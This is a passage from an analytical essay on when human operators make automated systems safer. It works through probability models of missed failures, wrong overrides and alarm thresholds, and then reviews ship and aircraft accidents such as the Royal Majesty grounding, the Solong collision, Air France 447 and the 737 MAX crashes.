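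Such a rise in *m* is plausible. Tan et al. point out that operators may relax their monitoring when automation has a record of high reliability, and that the problem is worse when automation degrades without any sign. Experimenters can measure *m* by deliberately making automation fail. But missed failures become more common only if *m* rises by a larger factor than *p* falls. In this example, *m* would have to rise from 10% to 100% to keep the number of missed failures the same.

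Wrong overrides limit what supervision can achieve. A driver who has not seen a pedestrian might think his car is braking for nothing and press the accelerator. If *w* is 0.02%, the results for 100,000 occasions are as follows.

| Automation fails (*p*) | Operator misses (*m*) | Failures without an operator | Missed failures | Wrong overrides | Total with an operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 20 | 120 |
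| 0.1% | 50% | 100 | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| 0.04% | 50% | 40 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 0.01% | 50% | 10 | 5 | 20 | 25 |

In the first two rows, the operator makes the system safer. In the third, the operator catches 20 failures but causes another 20, and in the last, the operator causes more harm than he or she prevents.

The break-even point follows from comparing the two arrangements. Without an operator, the risk is simply *p*. The operator adds risk if *pm* + (1 − *p*)*w* is greater than *p*, which means that (1 − *p*)*w*, his wrong overrides, must exceed *p*(1 − *m*), the failures he catches. Solving for *p* gives:

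*p* < *w* / (1 − *m* + *w*)

With *m* at 50% and *w* at 0.02%, the operator adds risk once *p* falls below about 0.04%, or one occasion in 2,500. This break-even point rises with the share of failures the operator misses, from about 0.02% if he misses 10% to about 0.2% if he misses 90%.

This formula alone does not justify removing an operator. To use it, a company would need to know *p* to within a few parts in 10,000, and *p* includes failures in situations that the designers did not foresee. The formula also covers only the operator's power to override the automation. A ship's officer who does more harm than good by correcting a very reliable autopilot may still be needed to choose the course and watch for traffic. Designers can also reduce *w*, for instance by showing the driver what the car is braking for.

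### Counting the cost of each error

So far the model has treated a missed failure and a wrong override as equally harmful. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, provided a more general method based on expected value, in which an analyst multiplies the cost or benefit of each outcome by its probability and adds the results. They used it to decide whether a person or a machine should have the job of detecting failures. The analyst needs the rates at which each candidate misses failures and raises false alarms, the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions, and the prior probability of a failure. If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected cost of either candidate is:

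*p* × (miss rate) × (cost of a miss) + (1 − *p*) × (false-alarm rate) × (cost of a false alarm)

The override model is a special case in which the operator's wrong overrides count as false alarms, and missed failures and false alarms are weighted equally. Unsupervised automation is then equivalent to a detector that misses every failure and never raises a false alarm.

If one kind of error does more harm than the other, the break-even point moves roughly in proportion. If a missed failure does ten times as much harm as a wrong override, the operator is worth keeping until *p* falls to about 0.004%, instead of 0.04%. This might describe a ship near a shoal, where switching off a working autopilot means a few minutes of hand steering but missing a fault can put the ship aground. If a wrong override does ten times as much harm as a missed failure, the break-even point rises to about 0.4%. A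 driver who cancels emergency braking in front of a pedestrian may do far more damage than one who lets the car brake briefly for no reason.

The answer can therefore differ between functions of the same vehicle. It can also depend on the decision rule, and Sheridan and Parasuraman discussed some alternatives to expected value. For example, a regulator might refuse to accept a small chance of losing a ship in exchange for many small savings, even if the expected loss equalled the expected savings.

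### Why most alarms about rare dangers are false

The automation has to make the same kind of decision about the outside world. A car's collision detector must sort the objects it senses into threats and harmless things such as signs, bridges and parked cars. Suppose that one in 10,000 detected objects is a threat, and that the detector reacts to 99% of threats and 1% of harmless objects. Among a million detected objects, it reacts to 99 of the 100 threats and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless objects. Only 99 of its 10,098 reactions, or about 1%, are correct.

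A detector that makes few errors per object can still give far more false alarms than correct ones if harmless objects are much more common than threats. This is called the base-rate problem. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) showed that it affects even sensitive systems with low false-alarm rates, because collisions are so rare.

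Traffic data give a more realistic base rate. Farber and Paley used measurements of 35,689 pairs of vehicles on a motorway in Albuquerque, New Mexico, to simulate what happens when the vehicle in front stops. They estimated 173 crashes per million stops without a warning system. At that rate, more than a third of a detector's alarms would be false even if it caught 99.99% of impending crashes and reacted to only 0.01% of harmless stops.

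### What a higher threshold leaves to the driver

Designers can reduce false alarms without better sensors by raising the threshold, the amount of evidence that the detector requires before it reacts. Suppose the detector gives each object a score for how threatening it looks. Braking at a given score is worthwhile if the probability of a threat, multiplied by the cost of missing it, exceeds the probability that the object is harmless, multiplied by the cost of braking for nothing. By Bayes' theorem, the score must then be more common among threats than among harmless objects by at least this factor:

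(harmless objects per threat) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

If missing a threat is 100 times as bad as braking unnecessarily, and there are 9,999 harmless objects for every threat, the factor is about 100. If one object in 100 were a threat, the factor would be about one. Rare threats therefore justify a high threshold, even when missing one is much worse than a false alarm.

The detector then also misses more threats. The table shows the same detector at three thresholds, assuming that the scores of threats and of harmless objects follow bell curves of equal width. The figures are for a million detections, including 100 threats.

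| Harmless objects that trigger braking | Threats caught | Threats missed | False alarms | Reactions that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 1 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 82 | 18 | 100 | 45% |
| 0.001% | 65 | 35 | 10 | 87% |

No company could sell a car that braked needlessly 9,999 times for every 99 times it braked for a real threat. The stricter settings might be tolerable, but they leave 18 or 35 of every 100 threats to the driver, depending on the setting. Ford, for example, chose not to have its driver-assistance system slow for stationary vehicles when the car is travelling at high speed.

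A warning can have a lower threshold than automatic braking, because an unnecessary beep usually does less harm than an unnecessary stop. Designers of safety alarms often prefer false alarms to misses. But Jones, in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, points out that frequent unnecessary alerts make drivers trust the system less. An earlier warning gives the driver longer to react, but is more likely to be about a hazard that would have gone away by itself.

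Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled an operator and an automatic monitor as two detectors with partly correlated errors. They found that designers usually chose the alarm threshold that gave the monitor alone its best balance of hits and false alarms, which did not give the best performance for the pair. They recommended choosing the threshold with the operator's workload in mind, since a busy operator may have little time to check each alarm.

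The correlation matters most for the threats that the detector misses at a high threshold. At the strictest setting in the table, it misses 35. If the driver missed 10% of those, both would miss three or four. But the detector misses the threats that give it the weakest evidence, and some of these, such as a pedestrian in dark clothing at night, are also hard for a person to see. If the driver missed half of the 35, both would miss 17 or 18. Using the driver's miss rate for ordinary hazards would therefore underestimate how many threats both miss.

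## Accident investigations at sea

An operator who supervises automation can mistake a fault for normal running and do nothing, or mistake a normal control state for a fault and try to fix something that still works. Investigators of ship accidents can often use logs, recordings and testimony to compare what the crew believed with what the instruments showed.

In the model above, mistaking a fault for normal operation counts as a missed failure. The model has no category for the opposite mistake, in which the crew take normal operation for a fault. This is not a wrong override, since the crews in the accidents described below were right to want control. They made a mode error, because they did not know which console or autopilot had control. Such an error can use up the minutes in which a turn would still have saved the ship.

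### A fault taken for normal running: the Royal Majesty

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. At 22:25 the next evening it ran onto a shoal 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island, about 17 miles west of where its officers thought it was. No one was injured, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The fullest account is *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), by the NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents.

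The ship took its position from a GPS receiver, whose antenna was on the bridge roof. The antenna cable lay unsecured there, where anyone might trip over it, and someone had painted over it at least twice. About 52 minutes after departure, the cable had come far enough out of its connection for the receiver to lose the satellite signals (NTSB, 1997).

The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, as designed. Dead reckoning estimates a ship's position from its last known position and the distance and direction it has sailed since, as measured by its speed log and compass. On the Royal Majesty, the estimate did not account for wind and current pushing the ship sideways. An east-northeasterly wind pushed the ship off course at an average of about half a knot for more than 33 hours.

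The receiver signalled the change by chirping for one second, like a wristwatch, and showing the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a screen about three inches high. It also closed a switch that could have set off a separate alarm, but the installer had not connected one. The receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officers worked, so they probably could not hear the chirps or easily see the letters. All the watch officers knew what the letters meant and testified that they had not seen them on that voyage.

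The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's software did not check the mark. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter to the receiver's maker, Raytheon, traces this to a mismatch between two companies' designs. Under the industry's data standard, each message carried a code for the type of device that sent it. The standard had no code for a receiver working in dead-reckoning mode, so Raytheon kept the GPS code and changed a "valid" flag to "invalid". STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, assumed that data with a GPS code always came from satellites. It expected a receiver that had lost the satellite signal to send blank fields or a position that stopped changing. Both devices worked as their designers intended, but together they steered the ship using estimated positions.

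The autopilot had its own check on the receiver's position. According to an urgent letter NTSB (1995) issued soon after the accident, the autopilot calculated a position by dead reckoning and sounded a loud alarm if it was more than 200 metres from the receiver's. But the receiver was now using dead reckoning too, with the same kind of speed and compass data, so the two positions had similar errors. The autopilot also restarted its calculation from each position it accepted, which would have kept a slow drift from adding up to 200 metres. The check could catch a sudden jump in the GPS position, but not this fault.

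The ship carried one independent source of position, a Loran-C receiver, which used radio signals from stations on land. The autopilot could take its position from either receiver but could not compare the two. The officers had to do that themselves, and they had many other chances to discover the error.

| Time | Evidence available | Response |
|---|---|---|
| From 12:52 on 9 June | A recorder at the back of the bridge logged courses of 197° and 000° while the ship steered about 336° | It was still logging them when the ship reached Boston |
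| 17:00 and 18:00 on 10 June | Loran-C position | The chief officer testified that it was within about a mile of the GPS position |
| 18:45 to 19:20 | A radar target where he expected the first buoy of the Boston traffic lanes | He took it for the buoy, although glare kept him from seeing it |
| About 20:30 | A yellow light, then several high red lights, to port | The lookouts reported them, and the second officer took no action |
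| By 21:45 | No sign of the second buoy | The second officer told the master that he had seen it |
| Soon after 22:10 | Blue and white water dead ahead | A lookout reported it, and the ship sailed through it |

The chief officer's evidence about the Loran-C is hard to accept. By 17:00 the ship had been drifting off its line for 28 hours and was probably more than ten miles from it, and after the grounding the Loran-C showed the correct position. The target he saw on radar was almost certainly a different buoy, about 15 miles from the one he expected, which marked the edge of the shoals. The red lights were probably on radio towers on Nantucket, which ships in the traffic lanes are normally too far away to see.

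The second officer said he had reported seeing the missing buoy because he had "checked the GPS and was on track", and because the radar might have failed to pick it up. This is automation bias, which means following an automated cue instead of checking other evidence. A fishing vessel had also radioed a cruise ship at about 20:42 and given the ship's true position. That position was some 17 miles from where the GPS display had led the second officer to believe he was, so the call seemed to be meant for someone else. NTSB thought it reasonable that he did not respond, given the distance and the fact that the call did not sound urgent.

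The master checked on his officers often, asking about the first buoy three times and visiting the bridge twice during the last watch. But each time he looked at the positions on the chart and the map on the radar screen, which both came from the GPS. The map showed the ship within 200 metres of its planned track. He did not look at the Loran-C, partly because his officers had told him that they had passed both buoys.

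The echo sounder's alarm was another safeguard that should have worked whatever the officers believed. The echo sounder measures the depth of water under the hull, and the crew normally set its alarm at three metres. In the last hour the ship crossed shoals shallow enough to trigger the alarm at that setting, but investigators found it set at zero, which the crew used in harbour to stop it from sounding continuously.

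The officers' experience may also have misled them. The GPS had often lost its signal before, for a few minutes at a time, and when it did, the map jumped about on the screen and the autopilot's position alarm usually went off. The crew had therefore learned to expect a GPS failure to be obvious. The autopilot's manual had warned that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly, and suggested automating the supervision as the next stage of development.

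In its formal finding of probable cause, the NTSB cited the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge, the company's failure to train them in it, defects in the system's design and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on signs that the ship was off course. The second officer had joined the ship less than six weeks earlier and had three weeks of training on the job. The NTSB also concluded that a connected external alarm, or an alarm that somebody had to silence, would have alerted the officers soon after they left Bermuda.

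### A working system taken for a broken one

On 21 August 2017 the American destroyer USS John S. McCain was overtaking a tanker, the Alnic MC, in the crowded Singapore Strait. The helmsman was controlling both the steering and the propellers. The commanding officer ordered another sailor to a neighbouring console, the lee helm, and the crew began transferring control of the propellers there. In doing so, one of them unintentionally transferred the steering as well. The crew had about three minutes to understand what was happening.

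The helmsman reported a loss of steering, but nothing had broken. Steering was available the whole time at the other console, according to a summary of the investigation by GlobalSpec, an engineering news site. To a helmsman, a wheel that has failed feels the same as one whose control has moved to another console. The crew did not establish in time which console had control.

The crew's attempts to recover made the situation worse. According to the NTSB, the lee helmsman slowed only the port propeller, so the greater thrust on the starboard side turned the ship faster to port, towards the tanker. The bridge team did not notice the mismatch because nobody was watching how he carried out his orders. Sailors at an emergency steering position in the stern then briefly put the rudders to port by mistake, which delayed the turn away. The NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain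 and Tanker Alnic MC* (2019) records that ten sailors died and 48 were injured.

The crew were steering in a backup manual mode. This mode had no safeguard against accidental transfers, so one console could take the steering without the other's agreement. Less automation thus made this mode error easier to commit. The NTSB's press release on its findings, *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight*, gives the main causes in its title. It lists two contributing factors: the use of the backup mode and the bridge team's failure to follow the emergency procedure for lost steering, which required them to warn nearby ships. The US Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* also criticizes the decision to move thrust control between consoles while the ship was in a congested waterway.

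HMNZS Manawanui, a survey ship of the New Zealand navy, was lost in a similar way in October 2024. It was working close to a reef off Samoa when the crew tried to turn away from the land and the ship did not respond. The autopilot was still on and was holding the ship's course towards the reef, but the crew believed that the thrusters, the swivelling propellers that steered the ship, had failed. In the few minutes they had, they did not check the bridge panel that showed whether the autopilot was engaged. The ship ran aground, caught fire and sank, but all 75 people on board survived. The navy's court of inquiry found that the direct cause was a series of human errors that left the autopilot engaged when the crew should have switched it off.

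On both ships, the crew believed that equipment had broken down, so they tried the wrong remedy. Trying other ways of moving the ship or looking for the fault makes sense if a thruster has failed, but if the autopilot has control, the crew only needs to press a button. Checking the control state first takes a few seconds and would show whether this simpler explanation is correct, but a crew that already believes in a breakdown has little reason to check.

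### The Solong: a disputed case

On the morning of 10 March 2025, the container ship Solong ran into the tanker Stena Immaculate, which was anchored off the Humber estuary in England with about 220,000 barrels of jet fuel on board. The fuel ignited, and Mark Pernia, a seaman working at the Solong's bow, died. The Solong's master, Vladimir Motin, was alone on the bridge. He later said he had pressed the wrong button while trying to switch off the autopilot and had then suspected a fault in the steering gear.

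Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) has not endorsed that account. Its *Interim report on the investigation of the collision* (2025) sets out the facts but gives no cause. The Solong had kept almost the same heading for eight hours and was moving at about 16 knots when it struck. Neither ship had a dedicated lookout on the bridge. Visibility in the area was reportedly between a quarter of a mile and two miles. MAIB investigates to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, and British law bars courts from using its report to decide who was at fault.

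The rest of the evidence comes from Motin's manslaughter trial in early 2026. He told the court that visibility was three miles and that he was comfortable keeping watch alone, according to The Maritime Executive's *Solong’s Captain Defends Actions, Suggests Steering Problems* (2026). He also said that a company representative had told him a few days earlier that a sister ship's rudder had jammed without any alarm, and that restarting the steering pump had fixed it.

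On his account, he noticed the tanker on his instruments 30 minutes before the collision and was watching it by eye from three miles away. He decided to change course at one mile, which left about four minutes. He pressed what he thought was the button for manual steering, ordered a large rudder angle and got no response. He then looked at the controls, where a picture of a robot's head marked the autopilot button. He said he mistook it for a smiling face and concluded that the ship was in manual steering. Remembering the sister ship, he tried restarting the pump. By then he was half a mile from the tanker, with a little under two minutes left.

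Baker (2026), the judge in *R v Vladimir Motin*, did not believe Motin's account and found it more likely that he had kept no proper lookout for more than half an hour and did not know the tanker was there until the ships collided or a moment before. The controls were simple, with the autopilot button above the manual one, and Motin had sailed with the new stickers for months without difficulty.

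That part of the reasoning is open to doubt, because skilled people do press the wrong one of two familiar controls, as the B-17 pilots did, and Baker acknowledged that the expert witnesses were master mariners with no special knowledge of behavioural science. Other evidence is harder to reconcile with Motin's account. He said nothing to his crew afterwards about losing the steering. For a full minute after the impact he did nothing except pull back the throttle, which suggests surprise. Above all, he could still have stopped the ship if he thought he could not steer. Baker was sure that Motin believed half a mile was enough for an emergency stop, yet the Solong went on at full speed, and Motin did not sound the alarm.

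Baker also pointed out that, oddly, Motin's conduct would have been worse if his story were true, because he would have knowingly sailed into the tanker without warning anyone. The judge therefore sentenced him on the more probable and less blameworthy version of events. The jury had convicted Motin of gross negligence manslaughter, and he received six years in prison.

The Solong's autopilot held its set course, and the tanker was on the radar for 36 minutes. If Baker is right, nobody was using that information, and the accident has more in common with the Royal Majesty's than with cases in which someone mistook a normal state for a fault. Unlike the Royal Majesty's, however, the Solong's automation had not failed.

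### Watch alarms and other lost backups

A watch alarm alerts others if the officer on the bridge falls asleep, collapses or leaves. Under IMO's standard, its timer runs for between three and 12 minutes. When it runs out, a light flashes on the bridge, and the officer has to press a reset button. If he does not, an alarm sounds on the bridge after 15 seconds, and a second one sounds 15 seconds later in the quarters of the master or another officer. Further alarms then call other crew members. At the longest setting, a ship moving at 16 knots would cover about three and a third nautical miles before anyone else knew something was wrong.

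Motin routinely sailed with this alarm switched off. In his sentencing remarks, Baker called this a knowing breach of the SOLAS treaty and blamed complacency and arrogance. The alarm's design also gives crews a motive to switch it off. It interrupts an officer who is awake every few minutes, almost never because of a real emergency, and it may wake the master if the officer is slow to reset it at night. This is the base-rate problem again. The officers most confident of staying alert have the least patience with the alarm, but their confidence doesn't guarantee that they will stay alert.

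It is doubtful whether the alarm would have saved Pernia. Baker did not find that it would have, and thought the suggestion speculative. The trial proceeded on the agreed basis that Motin was on the bridge, and the chief engineer and the cook were there with him for 20 to 30 minutes of the watch. A watch alarm detects only whether someone is present and able to press a button, and a man who is talking, reading or looking at his phone can press it without looking ahead. If Motin had been asleep, however, the alarm would have had time to wake the crew well before the collision.

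Crews also silence alarms that respond to the danger itself. When the tanker Hafnia Nile collided with another tanker, the Ceres I, near Singapore in July 2024, its collision alarms were off. These alarms sound when the radar calculates that another vessel will pass too close. In busy water, an alarm with a cautious setting may sound almost constantly. Silencing it makes the watch more bearable but also removes the warning about a ship that is on a collision course. The Royal Majesty's crew had set their depth alarm to zero in harbour for much the same reason, and it was still at zero when they reached the shoals.

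A working backup can also be useless if the crew don't know how to operate it. Schuler (2026), in *ATSB*, reports on the Australian investigation of the Matthew Flinders III, a cargo ship that lost its steering in Bass Strait, between Tasmania and the mainland. The crew correctly recognised that the cause was a mechanical fault. A backup steering system was available, but they could not use it because of gaps in their training, and the ship went without steering for more than eight hours. Unlike the crew of the John S. McCain, they had plenty of time and the right diagnosis. An engineer who calculates the chance of losing steering by multiplying the failure rates of the main and backup systems would miss this case, because the backup had not failed.

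### Patterns across 30 groundings

Individual accidents show that these patterns can happen, but not how common they are. *Human Machine Interaction Failure Modes in Maritime Grounding Accidents* (Kaci and Sharma, 2026) looked for recurring patterns in 30 groundings investigated by MAIB. All happened in or after 2012, when electronic charts were becoming compulsory. From the reports, Kaci and Sharma extracted 569 decision points, moments when someone's action or failure to act changed the ship's margin of safety. They recorded whether each involved factors such as fatigue, a lone watchkeeper, delay and overreliance on automation, then used statistical methods to find which factors tended to occur together.

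Two combinations accounted for about 63% of the variation in the main analysis. In what Kaci and Sharma call passive navigation, a single watchkeeper relies on automation, does not use available information and fails to make necessary decisions. In overloaded navigation, the team is active but has too much to do. Its members misunderstand one another, juniors hesitate to challenge their seniors, and corrections come late.

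The Royal Majesty case resembles the passive pattern in many ways, although the officer on the bridge had two lookouts, who reported what they saw. The John S. McCain case is closer to the overloaded pattern. But the two patterns do not match the two misreadings exactly. Kaci and Sharma did not record whether crews mistook a fault for normal operation or a normal state for a fault, so their study cannot show which mistake is more common.

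They also overstate their result when they say the analysis has proven that groundings are not random events. Some of their factors overlap by definition, since an officer who does not use the available information will usually omit the decision it required. The 569 decision points are not independent either, because each accident contributed 19 of them on average. Every voyage in the sample also ended in a grounding. Lone watchkeepers rely on autopilots on many voyages that end safely, and only a comparison with those voyages could show how much this combination adds to the risk of grounding.

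## Accident investigations in aviation

Airliners carry recorders that store instrument readings and control movements throughout a flight, so investigators can often determine to the second when the automation acted and when the pilots responded. The four cases described here involve different combinations of automation failure and human error, and all involve a stall, real or falsely detected. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, which reduces the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air. On Qantas flight 72 and the two Boeing 737 MAX flights, software lowered the nose to counter a stall that was not happening. On Turkish Airlines 1951 and Air France 447, a real stall developed and the crews did not recover from it.

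### Qantas 72: false data that passed the checks

On 7 October 2008 an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia with 315 people on board when its nose dropped abruptly. The drop threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of Australia's transport accident investigators, reconstructs the aircraft's control logic in unusual detail.

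The aircraft had three units that measured its speed, height, angle of attack and other quantities. One of them began sending brief false values, or spikes, probably because it was attaching the label for one quantity to the value of another. It did not mark the false angles as invalid. The flight control computers checked the three angles of attack 25 times a second, in the following way:

1. They normally used the average of units 1 and 2. The sensors for units 2 and 3 were close together on the right side of the aircraft, so in a sideslip both could be wrong in the same direction and outvote the correct one.
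2. If unit 1 or 2 differed too much from the middle value of the three, the computers ignored the current readings and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
3. If the difference lasted more than one second, they rejected that unit for the rest of the flight.
4. When the 1.2 seconds were over, they accepted the next readings from units 1 and 2 without comparing them with unit 3.

The flaw was in the last step. The computers did not reject a unit for a spike shorter than one second, and if a second spike was present when the 1.2 seconds ran out, they treated it as genuine. Airbus's simulations reproduced the first drop with a false reading of 50.6 degrees from unit 1 and a true one of 2.3 degrees from unit 2, which average about 26. Two functions then moved the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail that raise and lower the nose. The function that guards against a stall added four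 degrees, and the one that counters a tendency to pitch up at high speed added six. An average above 30 degrees would have switched off the first function, so the drop would have been less severe if the false reading had been high enough.

The aircraft had three primary flight control computers, each with two channels that checked each other. Different teams had written the software for the two channels, but from the same specification, so every copy had the same flaw. Because the channels sampled the data at slightly different moments, they did detect a discrepancy, but only once the nose was going down. Control then passed to another computer with the same logic, so for this fault the backups were completely dependent in THERP's sense.

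The crew had two minutes and one second between the first false data and the first drop. The autopilot disconnected almost at once, and the captain took over. Contradictory stall and overspeed warnings kept sounding, and the speed and height on his display fluctuated. He turned to the standby instruments and the other pilot's display, which were working. Caution messages kept appearing, but none included an instruction to switch off the faulty unit's air data, the only action that would have prevented the drop, and none indicated a problem with the flight controls. The ATSB concluded that nobody could reasonably have expected the crew to switch off that data.

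When the nose went down, the captain pulled back immediately, but for about two seconds his control stick had no effect. The aircraft lost 690 feet before he brought it back to its assigned height. A second, milder drop followed less than three minutes after the first, and he then flew by hand to a landing at Learmonth. The automation had wrongly overridden the operator, the reverse of an operator error described in the simple model of supervision set out earlier.

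The ATSB found that the accident resulted from a limitation in Airbus's software combined with a rare failure of the data unit, and it praised the crew's judgment. Airbus had introduced the limitation while correcting a different problem found in flight tests before the A330 entered service. This was the only such event in more than 28 million flight hours, which met the certification standard for a failure of this severity. The same data unit had produced spikes on a flight in 2006. Investigators knew of only three cases in 128 million operating hours for this type of unit, and two of them involved this unit, so the average failure rate for the type would have understated its risk. They never established what triggered the spikes.

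### Turkish Airlines 1951: idle engines and an unwatched speed

On 25 February 2009 a Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul crashed in a field about 1.5 kilometres short of a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Nine of the 135 people on board died, including all three pilots. The official account is the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010).

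The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground by bouncing radio waves off it. During the approach, the left one gave a height of minus eight feet and marked the reading as valid, so the systems that depended on it did not switch to the right one. One of these systems was the autothrottle, which controls engine power. Just before touchdown, when the aircraft is below 27 feet with its flaps extended, the autothrottle enters a mode called "retard flare" and reduces the engines to idle. The false height met this condition while the aircraft was still close to 2,000 feet up.

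The autopilot was using the right-hand altimeter, which was accurate, and kept the aircraft on the glide path, the sloping line down to the runway. As the speed fell, it kept raising the nose to maintain lift. Each function responded properly to its own data, but together they were leading to a stall.

The crew had some evidence of the altimeter error. The captain's display showed the false height, and the observing pilot had mentioned the error to him. According to SKYbrary's *B738, vicinity Amsterdam Netherlands, 2009*, the false height also set off warnings about the landing gear. But the manuals did not explain that the autothrottle relied on the left altimeter, even when the pilot on the right was flying with the right-hand autopilot. The display did show the word "RETARD", but Dekker (2023), who wrote a human factors report on the accident, points out that no indication was unique to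 the retard flare mode and that no light or warning revealed the altimeter's fault.

The approach hid the problem because the crew would have expected the engines to be idling. Air traffic control had brought the aircraft in above the glide path, so it had to lose both height and speed to get down to it. The engines idled for roughly 100 seconds, and the aircraft kept its selected speed for about the first 70. The crew were also busy. They had tried to engage the second autopilot, as their airline trained them to do, but this disconnected the first one (AeroSafety World, 2010). The captain was teaching the first officer, who was new to the route, and they were still working through the landing checklist.

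At 750 feet the speed fell below the selected 144 knots. At 126 knots the frame around the speed reading changed colour and began to flash. Nobody reacted until the stick shaker, a device that vibrates the control column shortly before a stall, started at 460 feet. The Board estimates that nobody was closely watching the speed and the angle of the nose for about 24 seconds.

The first officer responded at once by pushing the control column and the throttles forward. The captain then took control, which probably interrupted the first officer. The autothrottle was still on and pulled the throttles back to idle. The pilots applied full power nine seconds after the warning began. By then the aircraft had stalled and was about 350 feet above the ground, too low to recover.

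The Board attributed the crash to the altimeter fault, the failure to monitor speed and the faulty recovery. It also criticized the decision to continue below 1,000 feet, where the airline's rules required the crew to abandon the approach in poor visibility if the aircraft was not ready to land. Boeing had discussed two similar incidents in 2004, in which the autothrottle entered the same mode at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. It decided they were not a safety problem, partly because pilots would have enough warning to intervene. Boeing also had little idea how often the altimeters failed, because pilots reported only a fraction of the cases. Two comparable incidents occurred shortly before the crash, and the crews reported neither. In terms of the earlier model, Boeing underestimated both how often the automation failed and how often pilots would miss the failure.

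### Air France 447: automation that withdrew as designed

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The aircraft measured its airspeed using pitot probes, small forward-facing tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. According to *Final Report* (2012), a presentation by France's air accident investigation agency, the BEA, the sequence began when ice crystals blocked these probes and the measured speeds disagreed. The autopilot then disconnected, and the flight controls changed to "alternate law", a fallback mode without the usual protection against stalling.

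Airbus had intended the autopilot to disconnect in this situation, because an autopilot without reliable speed readings may do more harm by continuing than by stopping. But the blocked probes caused the crew to lose the autopilot, the speed readings and the stall protection together, at night and near a storm, while the captain was resting and two copilots were in charge.

The safe response was to keep the nose and the engine power close to where they had been and work through the checklist for unreliable speed. Instead, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 to nearly 38,000 feet, losing speed. Less than 50 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning began to sound continuously. It sounded for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*.

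There are several possible explanations for the crew's silence, and the recordings do not show which is right. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the crew recognised the loss of reliable speed data but did not carry out the checklist. It suggests they may have thought the stall warnings were false, or mistaken the shaking of a stalled aircraft for a sign of excessive speed. News Tribune adds that another alarm rang for 34 seconds and, in the investigators' words, "saturated the aural environment". The aircraft also had no display of its angle of attack, the only reading that would have identified the stall directly.

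The stall warning became misleading because, according to Flying, its design made it switch on and off at very low speeds. The computers treated the angle of attack as invalid when the measured airspeed was too low, so the warning stopped in the deepest part of the stall. When the pilot lowered the nose, the speed rose and the warning came back, so the correct action seemed to set off the alarm and pulling back seemed to silence it.

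The speed readings recovered after about a minute, but by then the aircraft was stalled. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but did not work out what was happening in time. The aircraft hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection.

Besides the blocked probes and the control inputs, BEA's presentation cites the crew's failure to connect the lost speed readings with the right procedure and their late recognition that the aircraft was leaving its flight path. Airbus and Air France already knew about the probes' weakness, and AVweb reports that they had begun modifying aircraft two days before the crash. Europe's aviation safety regulator, EASA, had considered the icing incidents and decided not to make new probes compulsory. Like Boeing's view of the altimeter, this decision left crews to handle a known fault.

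### The 737 MAX: one sensor and repeated commands

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Both flights used new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, and in both a false angle-of-attack reading activated the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

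Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled at high angles of attack. MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The stabiliser is more powerful than the elevators, which pilots move with the control column. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column also stopped an unwanted movement of the stabiliser. Boeing disabled this cut-out for MCAS because MCAS had to work while a pilot was pulling back. Pilots could still interrupt MCAS with the electric trim switches on their control wheels, which also move the stabiliser, or cut the stabiliser's electric power.

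| | Original MCAS | Revised MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Basic conditions | Autopilot off, flaps retracted, high measured angle of attack | The same |
| Source of the angle | One sensor | Two sensors; MCAS shuts off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| Repetition | Could start again five seconds after the pilot stopped trimming | One activation each time the angle becomes too high |
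| Strength | Up to 2.5 degrees of stabiliser movement per activation, with no limit on the total | Never more than pilots can counter with the control column |

At low speed, a single activation of the original version of MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX took just over nine seconds to reach its limit. Several activations in a row could move the stabiliser so far that pulling back on the column no longer kept the nose up. The pause after each correction made the fault harder to recognise, because the problem seemed to go away whenever the pilot trimmed.

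In its safety assessment, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted stabiliser movement, begin to correct it within about four seconds, and then treat it like any other runaway stabiliser. But a real sensor fault caused other problems too. SINTEF (2020) reports that on Lion Air 610 the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed by 21 degrees during the take-off run, and the stick shaker started as the nose wheel left the ground. The crew then received warnings that the two pilots' speed and altitude readings disagreed. MCAS became active only later, when the crew retracted the flaps. The NTSB noted in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had moved the stabiliser without reproducing the other alerts that a faulty sensor would set off.

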